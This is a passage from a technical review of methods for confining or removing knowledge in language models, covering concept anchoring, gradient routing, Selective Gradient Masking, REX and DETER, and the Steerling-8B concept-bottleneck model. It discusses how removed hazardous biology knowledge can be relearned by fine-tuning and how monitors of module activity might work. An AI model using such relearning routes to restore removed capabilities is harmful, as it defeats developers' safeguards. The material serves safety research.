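With this pooling, most of the alignment appeared at the first colour, and colours unrelated to red stayed about as far from the anchor as in models without anchoring. Because the label had always depended on the first colour, the pull might have settled on the first position regardless of its colour. Fraser removed this possible shortcut in the next experiment by letting either colour trigger the label, and the pull shifted to the position of red in each line. This version separated red from the other colours just as well as one that was given the correct position.

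At the start of training, no state is close to the anchor, so something other than closeness must favour "red", probably how often each token has a label. When pure red is the first colour in an equation, it has a label 8% of the time, while the plus sign, which is in every equation, has one 0.12% of the time. Repulsion acts on both tokens every time they appear, so relative to repulsion, the pull on "red" is about 67 times as strong as the pull on the plus sign. Once "red" is slightly closer to the anchor, pooling directs more of the pull to it, which brings it closer still.

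If this explanation is right, the method finds whichever token best distinguishes labelled lines from the rest, which in these equations is "red". A lie may contain no such token, because the same words would be honest in another context. The anchor could then attach to whatever else best distinguishes the passages labelled as lies, such as a phrase typical of the website they came from. Concentrating the pull too much also carries some risk. Of the settings Fraser tried, only the softest kept intermediate colours properly graded in every run.

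### Accuracy and grading

All the anchored models had an exact-match accuracy within 0.02 of the unanchored baseline. Linear probes could still decode the cube of colours about as well as they could without anchoring, although Fraser calls the probe comparison noisy. Fraser also increased the anchoring strength until accuracy fell, and the main experiments used strengths well below that point. These results deserve some trust because Fraser fixed the hypotheses and pass criteria for all six anchoring experiments before running them, and reports that several hypotheses failed.

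The accuracy figure is good evidence that anchoring did not harm the task in general, but weaker evidence about equations that contain red. If all colours are equally common, pure red is one of the two colours being mixed in only 0.9% of equations, so a model could fail on all of them and still be within 0.02 of the baseline. Accuracy on equations that contain red would be more informative, both as a check that anchoring does no harm and as the starting point for any later test of suppression.

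How the model grades similar colours is also unsettled. Fraser compared this grading with a target based on how suppression had behaved in the autoencoder, but the measured curve looks more like an S, with strong alignment for colours close to red and then a steep drop. Fraser did not pursue this, reasoning that what matters is how well one can steer the model. But the shape of the curve matters for predicting side effects. Fraser and Wielopolski's estimate of the damage to each colour assumed that alignment inside the network matches similarity between colours. With an S-shaped curve, suppression would affect near-reds almost as much as red, and a developer would have to measure the alignments instead of deriving them from colour similarity.

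### Routes around an intervention

These experiments show that Fraser could place red on a chosen axis, but not that anyone can remove it. In an update from about August 2026, Fraser wrote that intervention was still untested and scheduled it for the project's next stage. Fraser had added no results to that page by mid-November. Fraser expects suppression to reduce accuracy to near chance on equations with red and not to affect accuracy on the others.

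Attention is the main reason for doubt. To answer "red + blue =", the model has to bring information about both colours to the equals sign, where it predicts the next token. Larger models do arithmetic in a similar way. *All for One* (2025) found that language models solve mental arithmetic at the last token, using information transferred from the other tokens. *InfoFlow* (2026) found that after one attention layer, a token's state retains information from its own position and from the position it attended to most.

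Suppose the state of "red" is exactly v, the anchored direction. Attention multiplies it by two learned matrices, W_v and W_o, before adding it elsewhere, so the equals sign receives a multiple of vW_vW_o. This vector need not point along v. If it doesn't, subtracting the v component at the equals sign leaves the information about red intact. Subtracting the v component from the state of "red" before the first attention layer would prevent the copy, provided nothing else in that state identifies the colour.

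The uniform pull was too broad, but it pushed the states at other positions toward v whenever red was present, so it may have kept more of the copied information where suppression could reach it. Pooling pulls mainly on the original token and much less on the copies. The setting that places the concept most neatly may therefore not be the one that allows it to be removed most completely.

The colour could also survive suppression through the residual stream. If a unit-length state has an alignment of 0.9 with v, suppression leaves a remainder of length √(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 0.44. The autoencoder's decoder received this shortened activation without rescaling. In an nGPT-style network, the next block rescales the state to length 1, which more than doubles the remainder if the block contributes little. If the remainder still identifies the colour, later layers receive an amplified copy of it. Suppression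 in this network may therefore behave more like weight ablation in the autoencoder, where rescaling made the results vary between runs. Fraser has since found that giving the deleted colour a fixed replacement solved that problem in the autoencoder, and it might help here too.

Later layers can also compensate for what an intervention removes. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that disabling one attention layer in a language model caused another to take over part of its work. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) disabled single attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention layer) in several model families and found similar compensation, though it was incomplete and varied greatly between prompts. Both studies disabled components rather than directions, so they are a reason to test for compensation but don't predict how large it would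 be.

Finally, the model may hold a second representation of red that the anchor did not affect. One of Fraser's experiments without anchors used two names for each colour, a word and a hex code, such as "red" and "#f00". The model learned to mix colours in both notations, but it treated a named colour as a single concept and processed a hex colour one channel at a time. The representations stayed separate even when training included equations that combined the two notations and the model could solve them. This is the fragmentation that motivated anchoring, and it appeared in a network with only 64 dimensions. Fraser has not yet tested whether an anchor trained on the word would also capture the hex code.

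## Confining knowledge to parameters set aside for it

Anchoring controls where a concept appears in a network's activations. Developers can also control which of the network's parameters learn from which training examples. If only a small, known group of parameters learns from texts about virology, a developer can delete that group after training and, ideally, the knowledge with it. This method suits targets such as security knowledge, which may not correspond to a single direction in the activations.

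Developers can already keep a subject out of a model by filtering texts about it out of the training data. Reserving parameters for the subject requires similar labels and a more complicated training procedure, so it is only worthwhile if it does something that filtering can't.

### Masks on the learning signal

In the forward pass of each training step, the network turns an example into a prediction. In the backward pass, the training algorithm works back from the loss to calculate each weight's gradient, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight changed. The algorithm then changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

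Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed multiplying these gradients by a mask that depends on the example. In the simplest case, the update to a weight w on example x becomes

w ← w − η × m(x) × ∂L/∂w

where η is the step size, L is the loss and m(x) is the mask. Suppose two weights have gradients of 0.3 and −0.5, the step size is 0.1, and the mask is 1 for the first weight and 0 for the second. The first weight falls by 0.03 and the second stays where it is, so only the first learns from this example. A negative mask makes a weight worse at the example, and Cloud and colleagues used a value of −0.75 in one of their experiments.

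Masking gradients leaves the forward pass and the loss unchanged, whereas anchoring adds terms to the loss. In their own experiments, Cloud and colleagues applied the masks to activations. When a mask blocks the gradient at one number in an activation, the weights that produce that number get no updates through it.

### One word on one dimension

The closest precedent for anchoring in a transformer is an experiment with the word "California". Cloud and colleagues trained a language model with 303 million parameters on educational web text. In layers 6 to 18, wherever the next token was "California", they let the gradient pass through only the first number of the residual stream, so only the weights that write to that number could learn from those positions.

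After training, they ranked the vocabulary by how closely each token's output direction aligned with this dimension. "California" came first. "Oregon", "Colorado", "Texas" and "Sacramento" were in the top ten, although the mask had never applied to them. The top 300 also included "Schwarzenegger" and "almonds", and some tokens with no obvious connection to California, such as "Honda" and "timeout".

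Changing this one number also changed what the model wrote. Cloud and colleagues shifted it by −30 after layer 10 and printed five samples. Four mention California, some in broken sentences, and the fifth is mostly about the vagus nerve.

The negative sign shows that routing fixed the axis but not which end would represent California. An anchor fixes both. The method also did not reserve the dimension for California, because all other tokens could still train the weights that write to it. Fraser needed a repelling term to keep other colours off red's axis, and this experiment had no equivalent. The experiment tested adding the concept but not removing it.

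The labels were much better than those a safety application would have, because the token was its own label and so marked the exact position. The labelled positions were those where the model was about to write "California", so the dimension records what the model will output more than what it has read.

### Selective Gradient Masking

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) developed the idea into Selective Gradient Masking, a method for removing knowledge of whole subjects. In every layer, the method reserves one of the 32 attention heads and 64 hidden units, which are the intermediate numbers in the part that processes each token separately. Each layer has 2,048 or 4,096 hidden units, depending on the model. The weights attached to the reserved heads and units are the forget parameters, and all other weights are the retain parameters.

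The training data falls into three groups, with a different rule for each.

| Training text | Forward pass | Backward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the target subject | Whole network active | Only forget parameters change |
| Unlabelled | Whole network active | All parameters change |
| Labelled as safe to retain | Forget parameters set to zero | Only retain parameters change |

The rule for target texts keeps the rest of the network from learning from them. The rule for retained texts trains the network to predict those texts without the forget parameters, which prepares it for the deletion. This second rule needs only a fairly small share of the data. Shilov and colleagues labelled 25% of the harmless text as safe in one experiment and 10% in the other, and left the rest unlabelled. When training ends, the developer sets the forget parameters to zero, which is weight ablation applied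 to a part of every layer.

The masks here act on the gradients of weights, not of activations. Masking an activation's gradient also distorts the learning signal for everything earlier in the network, and it still lets training on target texts update the weights that carry hidden units' results back to the residual stream. The difference is large in practice. When Shilov and colleagues applied the original version of gradient routing, which masks activation gradients, to biology, the resulting model was about as good as a filtered model that had completed only 20% of its training.

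### Removing Spanish and removing biology

In the first experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million parameters on 1.2 billion tokens of simple children's stories, in English and in Spanish translation. The target knowledge was Spanish. To imitate a classifier that misses some Spanish stories, they left a share of them in the unlabelled text. With 1% left in, the ablated model was almost as bad at Spanish as a model that had never seen any. A model trained on filtered data, with the same 1% missed, was better at Spanish than the ablated model. The ablated model was slightly worse at English than the filtered model, at about the level the filtered model had reached 80% of the way through its training.

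A model may have a high loss on Spanish text because it assigns tiny probabilities to Spanish words, even though it still has the knowledge needed to predict them. Shilov and colleagues therefore trained a correction to the output biases before measuring the loss. This guards against the weakness that Samanta and colleagues exposed by restoring a single output bias.

Spanish is easy to separate from English because the two share few words, but biology overlaps much more with related subjects. For the second experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, using Wikipedia's own topic classifier for labels. Biology made up 3.7% of the text. They compared the result with those from a weak filter, which removed the biology articles, and a strict filter, which also removed medicine, chemistry and the environment.

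Each loss was converted into a compute penalty to make it easier to interpret. A penalty of 38% means an ordinary model could have reached the same loss with 38% less computation.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective Gradient Masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |

The method's main drawback is its penalty on general knowledge, which Shilov and colleagues report as 6% in their introduction and 5% in the detailed results. The filters have negative penalties because the computation they saved went to training on more text about other subjects. A developer choosing between masking and the weak filter would therefore be comparing a 5% loss from masking with a 10% gain from the filter.

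Shilov and colleagues conclude that masking gives a better trade-off than filtering, because it leaves the model worse at biology for any given loss on retained subjects. Their training curves support this, but the choice looks closer in the finished models, where the weak filter removed nearly as much biology knowledge as masking and did far less damage to medicine and chemistry. The researchers concede that these results might make filtering look practical, but argue that larger models could learn a dangerous subject from the few examples a filter misses.

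The model already had a penalty of 85% on biology before the forget parameters were deleted, so some of the removal came from never learning the subject well. The reserve of one head and 64 hidden units per layer may have been too small, or too little of the network may have been free to adapt. With looser masks and a larger reserve, the penalty was 30% before deletion and 88% after. That design is better for a developer who also wants to keep a capable version, but it removes less than the weak filter does.

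### Absorption and leakage

The main argument for reserving parameters is that it may limit what the rest of the network learns from target texts that nobody has labelled. A filter lets these texts through, and the whole network learns from them. Cloud and colleagues proposed that a routed network would show an effect they called absorption, in which labelled examples first build useful features in the reserved parameters. Those features are also active on similar unlabelled examples, where they already reduce the error, so the rest of the network has less to learn.

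A small calculation shows why this could work. Suppose a prediction is the sum of a contribution a from the reserved parameters and a contribution b from the others, the correct value is 1, and the loss is ½(1 − a − b)². The gradient with respect to b is −(1 − a − b). Its size is 1 when a and b are both 0, but only 0.1 when the reserved parameters already contribute 0.9 and b is 0. The unlabelled example still changes the other parameters, but only a tenth as much.

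This depends on the reserved parameters being active when the model trains on an unlabelled example. Cloud and colleagues tested an alternative, called DEMix, in which one module handles labelled target texts and another handles everything else. The second module operates without the first, so it has to learn the subject from any unlabelled target texts. Removing the target module made the model worse at the target subject only when every target text had a label.

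Shilov and colleagues measured how much knowledge ends up outside the reserved parameters. They trained ordinary models on English plus varying amounts of Spanish, then found the amount of Spanish that gave the same loss as their ablated model. In one run with 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens, the ablated model matched an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage is the ratio of these two numbers, 0.7%. For a filter, leakage is 100% by definition, because the model trains normally on all the unlabelled Spanish.

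In the 64-million-parameter model, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. It was consistently higher in smaller models, down to 8 million parameters, even though they reserved a larger share of their hidden units. Every model reserved the same number of units, which was 12.5% of the total in the smallest model and 3% in the largest. The trend is encouraging, but it covers only an eightfold range of sizes, and today's leading models are thousands of times larger.

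Shilov and colleagues also found some direct evidence for the mechanism. They switched off all masking in a trained model and calculated the gradients for individual stories. Spanish stories produced much larger gradients than English ones in the forget parameters, but gradients of similar size in the retain parameters. Leakage is the more convincing measurement because it reflects what the model learned.

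Absorption matters because labels for dangerous material are poor. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier that finds 98% of hazardous biology material, but only 44% of what it flags is hazardous. Filtering with it would discard over 8% of the training data. With absorption, a developer could label only the clear cases.

In the Spanish experiment, however, the hidden stories were chosen at random, so they resembled the labelled ones. Real classifiers don't miss examples at random. An exploit described in a forum thread without security vocabulary is easy to miss because it is unlike the labelled examples, and the reserved features may not be active on it either. The Wikipedia experiment comes closer to this problem, since articles on medicine contain biology without being labelled as biology. The masked model in that experiment learned less biology than the weakly filtered one, although both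 trained on those articles.

Absorption can also take in too much. The features that attract unlabelled biology presumably attract some medicine and chemistry too, which would help explain the 38% penalty. An earlier experiment by Cloud and colleagues had a worse version of this problem. They routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "antibodies", to 80 hidden units in each of the first eight layers of a 700-million-parameter model. Deleting those units raised the loss by 1.94 on ordinary web text and by only 1.69 on texts from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. The increase was larger on the WMDP texts only after they had trained the model on some ordinary text to repair it. Even after they retrained it on two virology documents, its loss was 0.18 above the original on the WMDP texts and 0.03 above on web text.

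### Relearning cost compared with filtering

Shilov and colleagues measured how much fine-tuning each Wikipedia model needed to relearn biology. They trained it on an even mix of biology and other text until it was as good at biology as an unfiltered model. They also tested RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which trains a finished model to scramble its internal states on the target subject. Like many methods applied after training, RMU is easy to reverse.

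| Method | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 92 million |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 92 million |

Masking was therefore about seven times as durable as RMU and about as durable as filtering. To relearn biology, the attacker needed about two thirds as much text as Wikipedia has on the subject (roughly 137 million tokens in total), which is not far from learning it from scratch.

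The masked model was slightly worse in general than the filtered ones, which could have slowed its relearning. To check, Shilov and colleagues repeated the test with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, when their general knowledge matched the masked model's. Masking then did about as well as the weak filter. The masked model's loss on biology fell faster at first, which they take as a sign that part of the removal was superficial.

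Reserved parameters allow a developer to offer the full model to vetted researchers and the ablated one to everyone else, whereas filtering the training data produces only a model without the knowledge. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) extends this approach to several subjects. Each layer has a large core and a small additional module for each subject, and the label on a text determines which modules are active and which are updated. After training, the developer can switch on any combination of modules. Roland and colleagues report that one such model approximates five separate models trained on filtered data.

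### Removable experts in a finished model

Most developers already have a trained model and would rather not train another from scratch. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces REX, a method intended to move hazardous knowledge into removable parts of a model after pretraining. REX works on mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many alternative blocks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Two of the three models used in the paper have 256 experts per layer and the third has 128. The router picks eight per token in all three.

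REX first counts how often the router picks each expert on hazardous and on general text. In every layer, it copies the eight experts whose counts differ most and weakens the originals. Training then continues with masks much like those of Shilov and colleagues. Hazardous text updates only the new experts, and general text updates only the old ones, with the new ones switched off. Additional loss terms push the router to send hazardous text to the new experts and general text to the old ones. Finally, the developer removes the new experts and applies a light round of RMU to the remaining model.

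The table gives accuracy for one of the models, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, on WMDP's biology questions, where guessing scores 25%, and on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

| Version of the model | WMDP biology | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 82.4% |
| New experts removed | 62.9% | 78.6% |
| RMU only, no experts moved | 41.6% | 81.8% |
| New experts removed, then RMU | 32.4% | 77.2% |
| The same, then ordinary fine-tuning | 63.0% | 79.4% |
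| Fine-tuned with the new experts in place, then removed | 42.8% | 78.7% |

The abstract reports that removing the experts lowers the biology score by 48.4 points and changes the MMLU score by less than three. Both figures compare two versions that had already been through RMU. Relative to the original model, removing the experts alone lowers the biology score by about 20 points, roughly a third of its margin above chance, and the complete procedure lowers the MMLU score by about five.

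In the same experiment, moving the knowledge to the new experts largely duplicated it. With those experts removed and no RMU, the model still scored 62.9%, so much of the knowledge was in the old parameters. When Jin and colleagues used RMU to clean those parameters and then put the experts back, the score returned to 80.8%, so the experts contained most of it as well. Masks used from the start of training avoid much of this problem because they limit what the other parameters learn.

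Still, the new experts do matter. In another of the models, removing them left the biology score at 64%, while removing the same number of randomly chosen original experts left it at about 79%. Fine-tuning also reversed the effect of RMU but not the effect of deleting the experts. It brought the cleaned Qwen model back to 63.0%, almost exactly its score before RMU, whereas a model treated with RMU alone went back up to 78.8%.

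Jin and colleagues emphasise the better figure of 42.8%, which they obtained by fine-tuning with the experts in place and removing them just before release. That figure applies when a developer fine-tunes a model before publishing it. If someone else fine-tunes the published model, 63.0% is the closer guide. Even that may be optimistic, because the fine-tuning data contained no life-science material and an attacker would use a lot of it.

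### Suppression without a reserved place

Removal of knowledge can also last without reserved parameters. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed the most medical documents from a web corpus, up to 20% of its tokens. To make the model worse at medicine, they also took one step of gradient ascent, which raises the loss, on the most medical of the removed documents after every 50 ordinary training steps. These gradient ascent steps can change any weight in the network.

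They then fine-tuned each model on PubMed, a collection of medical research texts, until it matched an unfiltered model. At about one billion parameters, this took 2.09 million tokens with their method, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone and 0.15 million after filtering and RMU. The advantage over filtering grew with model size, from 3 times as many tokens at 113 million parameters to 20 times as many at a billion. Their method reduced performance on biology questions only slightly more than filtering did.

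These token counts are small in absolute terms, as Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge, since 2.09 million tokens is about 0.01% of what the model saw in training. Filtering took 0.10 million tokens to undo here, compared with 85 million or more for Wikipedia. One likely reason is that the reference model in *DETER* had trained on general web text, so a filtered model may catch up on PubMed largely by getting used to its style. Token counts for relearning can therefore be meaningfully compared only within one experiment, and Glarou and Jaggi leave a comparison with Selective Gradient Masking to future work.

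One of their side experiments shows that a large rise in loss does not necessarily mean knowledge has been removed. Optimisers keep running averages of past gradients. When ordinary and suppressing steps shared these averages, the loss on PubMed rose by 10.99, compared with 0.47 when each kind of step had its own. The model with the larger rise was no harder to retrain, and nearly all of its extra loss disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning.

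*DETER* weakens the case for reserved parameters as a defence against relearning, because it beat filtering by a wide margin, while masking only matched filtering. But it produces a single model without the knowledge, with no module to restore that knowledge for trusted users. It also depends more on its filter, because ordinary training steps teach the whole network from any medical text the filter misses. Suppression counteracts this only as far as its effects spread beyond the documents it uses.

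### Known parameters and unknown activations

We can know which parameters learned a subject without knowing where it appears in the activations. Cloud and colleagues separated the two in an experiment with handwritten digits. An autoencoder compressed each image to 32 numbers. Images of 0 to 4 could train only the first half of these numbers, and images of 5 to 9 only the second half. They then trained a new decoder to reconstruct all the digits from the second half alone.

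Its average error on the digits 0 to 4 was 0.09, about the same as the 0.08 on the digits that had trained that half. Features learned from 6s and 9s were evidently good enough to describe a 3. The error on 0 to 4 rose to 0.33 only when Cloud and colleagues also penalised large activations, which discourages a network from representing more than the task requires. Masks control which examples train each part of a network, but a part can still carry information about other examples.

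Selective Gradient Masking does not tie biology to a direction in the residual stream. The forget parameters are spread over every layer, and no single number measures how much biology a text contains. The forget units may also be active on other subjects, because most of the harmless training text is unlabelled, and the model can use and update these units on that text as it does any other units. Cloud and colleagues suggest that a developer could detect the use of a capability by monitoring its module for strong activity, but they did not test this.

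The router in a mixture-of-experts model comes closer to providing a usable signal for monitoring, because it assigns a share to each expert for every token. In the models that Jin and colleagues trained, the new experts received 65% to 76% of the total on hazardous biology texts and at most 20% on general texts. On hazardous cybersecurity texts, they received only 35% to 47%. These figures are averages over many tokens, and using the router as a monitor would require measuring how often individual harmless conversations reach the levels seen on hazardous texts.

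Reserved parameters do allow a different kind of monitoring during training. At any checkpoint, a developer can switch them off and measure how much worse the model does on a set of biology questions. This is stronger evidence than a reading that only correlates with the subject, because it measures how much the parameters contribute to the model's answers. But it covers only what the questions test, misses knowledge that has leaked into other parameters, and doesn't show whether the model is using the knowledge in a particular conversation.

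A prompt cannot restore deleted parameters, but it can still supply the missing facts. Shilov and colleagues expect their models to be vulnerable to this, as filtered models are. A model with no knowledge of virology could still reason about a virology paper that a user pastes into the conversation, and deleting parameters does not make it refuse.

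## Steerling-8B, a language model built around labelled concepts

Guide Labs, a company that designs language models to be interpretable, has built a model with a named slot for each of 33,732 concepts. By comparison, Fraser anchored a single colour, and the masking methods confined one or a few subjects to known parameters. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) announced the eight-billion-parameter model in February, and a technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, followed in June. The evidence about the model comes from the company, except for one clinical test by outside researchers. Anyone can download and run Steerling-8B, but Guide Labs did not release the training code with it, so the training comparisons would be hard for outsiders to repeat.

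### Concept bottlenecks

Steerling-8B extends the concept bottleneck, a design that Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020 for classifiers. For example, a bottleneck network that identifies birds in photographs first scores features that people have named, such as wing colour and beak shape, and then predicts the species from those scores alone. Training requires labels for both the features and the species, but a user can then see which features led to an answer and correct a wrong score to get a new answer.

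A strict bottleneck works poorly for a language model because no list of named concepts covers everything that goes into predicting a word. When Ismail and colleagues adapted the design to generative models, they added a second, unlabelled channel for whatever the named concepts miss. Steerling-8B has this second channel and a third.

### From the hidden state to the next word

In an ordinary transformer, the last layer produces a hidden state h at each position in the text. The model multiplies h by the output weights W_y of every token y in its vocabulary, which gives each token a score, or logit. A higher logit makes the token more likely. Steerling-8B splits the hidden state into three parts before this last step:

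h = k̂ + û + ε

The first part, k̂, comes from the known concepts. A small network gives each of the 33,732 labelled concepts an activation between 0 and 1. The concept module multiplies each activation by that concept's embedding, a learned vector of 4,096 numbers, and adds up the results. The second part, û, comes in the same way from 101,196 discovered concepts, which have no labels and acquire their meanings during training. The residual, ε, is what the other two parts leave out. The finished model uses only the 32 strongest known concepts and the 128 strongest discovered ones at each position.

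Because the last step is linear, the logit splits in the same way:

logit of y = k̂ · W_y + û · W_y + ε · W_y

A single known concept with activation k and embedding K therefore contributes k × (K · W_y). Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, h was (3, 2), and the output weights for the word "fuse" were (1, 0.5).

| Part of the hidden state | Calculation | Result | Contribution to "fuse" |
|---|---|---|---|
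| Known concept "explosives" | 0.8 × (2, 1) | (1.6, 0.8) | 2.0 |
| One discovered concept | 0.5 × (1, 2) | (0.5, 1.0) | 1.0 |
| Residual | h minus the two rows above | (0.9, 0.2) | 1.0 |
| Total | | (3.0, 2.0) | 4.0 |

Switching off the explosives concept lowers the logit for "fuse" from 4 to 2, which makes the word about seven times less likely relative to any word that the concept doesn't affect. This calculation is exact, whereas a probe shows only that a concept can be read from the activations. However, a LessWrong post about the release, *Steerling-8B*, raises the worry that the labelled concepts may only look explanatory.

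The residual contains whatever the concepts leave out, so the three parts always add up to the original hidden state. The module therefore divides that state into parts without removing anything from it. An edit to a concept works only if the software keeps the residual fixed. If it recalculated the residual after switching off "explosives", the residual would become (2.5, 1.0), contribute 3.0 and bring the logit back to 4.

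Fraser chooses a concept's direction in advance, whereas Guide Labs chooses a name and an entry in a table and lets training find the direction. The direction is one of the model's parameters, so a developer can look it up at any point without searching for it. But it can move during training, and it will overlap with others, because 33,732 directions can't all be perpendicular in 4,096 dimensions.

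*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* argues that the module avoids superposition by giving each concept its own embedding. But these embeddings can still overlap, and none of the training losses pushes the known concepts apart. Random directions in this space have a typical cosine of about 1/64, so unrelated concepts may hardly interfere. Closely related concepts, such as two topics in chemistry, probably overlap much more.

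### The training losses

The training loss has four terms, which Guide Labs weighted equally:

loss = language modelling + concept + reconstruction + independence

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which learns by filling in randomly masked tokens and writes text in blocks of 64 tokens. The language-modelling term measures how well it fills in the masked tokens. The concepts don't require a diffusion model, since Guide Labs also attached the concept module to smaller models that predict the next token.

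The concept term compares the known concepts' activations with labels. Each label covers a chunk of about 150 to 256 tokens, so Guide Labs combines the activations k₁ to kₙ of the chunk's masked tokens into one probability that the concept occurs somewhere among them:

probability = 1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂) … (1 − kₙ)

If three tokens have activations of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.1, the combined probability is 0.757. When training raises this probability, the gradient on each token's score (before the function that maps it to between 0 and 1) is proportional to the token's activation. The first token gets 78% of the total gradient and the other two get 11% each. As with Fraser's soft minimum, the token that already expresses the concept most strongly gets the largest share.

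The labels list only the concepts that an automated annotator found, but the concept term treats every other concept as absent. If the annotator misses a concept, training lowers that concept's activation on a passage where it should be high.

The reconstruction term trains the discovered concepts to reproduce what remains of the hidden state after subtracting the contribution that the labelled concepts would make if their activations matched the labels. The independence term penalises covariance between the labelled and discovered parts, so that they don't carry the same information. Both terms update only the small network that produces the discovered concepts, not the transformer.

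### Labelling more than a trillion tokens

Guide Labs found no existing list of concepts that was broad enough, so it built one from samples of its training text. A language model wrote short descriptive tags for 44 million chunks of this text, producing about 14 million distinct tags. The company grouped these by meaning into 80,000 clusters, discarded about 17,000 incoherent ones, used the language model to name the rest, and merged near-duplicates. This left about 33,600 concepts. Guide Labs then added short lists for tone, references to demographic groups, and topics relevant to alignment.

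A smaller model learned to predict these labels and annotated the whole corpus, about 11 billion chunks containing 1.5 trillion tokens. Its labels are only loosely accurate. On unseen chunks, another language model rated the labels' relevance at 2.94 out of 5 on average. Guide Labs counted any rating of 2 or more as a success.

The concepts' names did better. In a comparison of only 34 concepts, people who saw the words most typical of a concept rated Guide Labs' name for it 3.98 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.50 for names that other people had written.

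Labelling everything has advantages over anchoring a handful of concepts. Developers don't have to guess which concepts will matter, and a harmless concept similar to a dangerous one gets its own slot. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* also points out that the vocabulary stays the same across model sizes and training runs. Developers can therefore compare two versions of a model by reading the same named concept in both.

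However, safety concepts get very little weight. Only eight of the 33,732 labels concern alignment, and since the concept term averages over all labels, those eight make up about 0.02% of it. Fraser's method instead applies all of its anchoring to the concept that matters. Adding labels also doesn't solve the problem with deception, which depends on intent that an annotator often can't see in the text.

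### What the module costs

The concept module accounts for about 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters, compared with 89% in Guide Labs' smallest test model. The share falls in larger models because the module grows in proportion to the width of the hidden state, while the rest of the transformer grows with the square of the width and with the number of layers. Guide Labs calculates that a module with the same concept list would account for less than 1% of the parameters in a model the size of today's largest.

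On seven benchmarks, the base model (the version without instruction tuning) averages 51.6%. Six open models of similar size, whose developers used 2 to 16 times as much computation, average 57.8%. Steerling-8B is therefore about 11% below their average in relative terms, which Guide Labs describes as within about 10%. It beats two older models, Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek 7B, and trails the other four by 8 to 16 points. The gap is larger for the instruction-tuned version, which averages 33.6% on a different set of six benchmarks, about a quarter below the 45.4% average of five comparable models.

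Neither comparison isolates the overhead of adding the concepts, because the models also differ in training text, design and compute. To isolate it, Guide Labs trained smaller models with and without the module. Its paper, *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, describes the overhead as small and constant across scales.

The paired comparisons cover a much narrower range of computation than the three orders of magnitude that the technical report cites for its evidence. The runs without the module used between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ operations, and those with it used between 10¹⁹ and 3 × 10²⁰. Steerling-8B took about 250 times as many operations as the largest of these runs, and there is no matching model without the module to compare it with.

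Some indirect evidence suggests that the module still increases loss only slightly at eight billion parameters. A curve fitted to the small models with the module predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, and the measured loss was 2.72. However, this evidence depends on the choice of curve. A simpler extrapolation predicted a loss of 2.25, considerably lower than the measured value.

### Four measures of interpretability

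Guide Labs tracked four measures of how well the module works.

| Measure | What it measures | Better | Base model | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | Error in predicting which labelled concepts occur in a chunk | Lower | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | Covariance between the known and discovered parts | Lower | 1.55 | 2.86 |
| Concept contribution | Share of a logit's total magnitude that comes from known and discovered concepts | Higher | 0.876 | 0.893 |
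| Known concept alignment | Rating from 1 to 5 of how well the words a concept promotes match its name | Higher | 3.77 | 3.81 |

Across the smaller models, all four measures improved as computation increased, with both next-token and diffusion training. This is the most encouraging result in the technical report, because larger models might have used their extra capacity to bypass the concepts. The trend is noisy, and computation alone explains 49% to 75% of the variation, depending on the measure.

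Larger models have better scores, but a single model's score can worsen as training continues. In the main training run, the independence loss stayed low until the final third, when it rose sharply. Changes to the training recipe brought it down to 1.55, but it rose to 2.86 after instruction tuning. This weakening of the separation is worrying because developers usually shape a model's behaviour toward users at this stage.

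Two of the measures are also less informative than their names suggest. The low concept loss can't show that the model detects concepts well, because nearly all of the 33,732 concepts are absent from any given chunk and almost any model would have a tiny loss. In a test on unseen text, the annotator assigned about eight labels per chunk. At that rate, a model that ignored the text and gave every concept the same average probability would have a loss of about 0.0023, which rounds to the value Guide Labs reports.

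Concept contribution counts both known and discovered concepts. In the example with "fuse", it would be 0.75, although the labelled concept supplies only half of the score. A model could do well on this measure even if most of its predictions depended on unnamed concepts.

To monitor a particular danger, a developer would need to know how often one concept's activation is correct, both when the model discusses the subject and when it acts on it. The developer can't learn this from averages over thousands of concepts.

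### Suppression and the harmful-prompt test

The technical report describes suppression as two operations. The first adds a fixed push away from the concept's direction to the hidden states, at every layer from a chosen one onward and at every position where the model has yet to write a token. The second lowers the logits of the tokens that the concept promotes:

new logit of v = old logit of v − s × max(0, W_v · e)

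Here, e is the concept's direction scaled to length 1, and s is the strength. The maximum makes the operation one-sided, as in Fraser's colour experiments. Without the maximum, suppressing a concept about academic and commercial publishing made unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" more likely.

In another respect, the method is cruder than Fraser's, because it subtracts a fixed amount whether or not the concept is present. If someone suppressed "explosives", the word "detonator" would get the same penalty in a bomb recipe, a war novel and a safety manual for miners. The second operation would have much less effect on a recipe that avoided the usual vocabulary.

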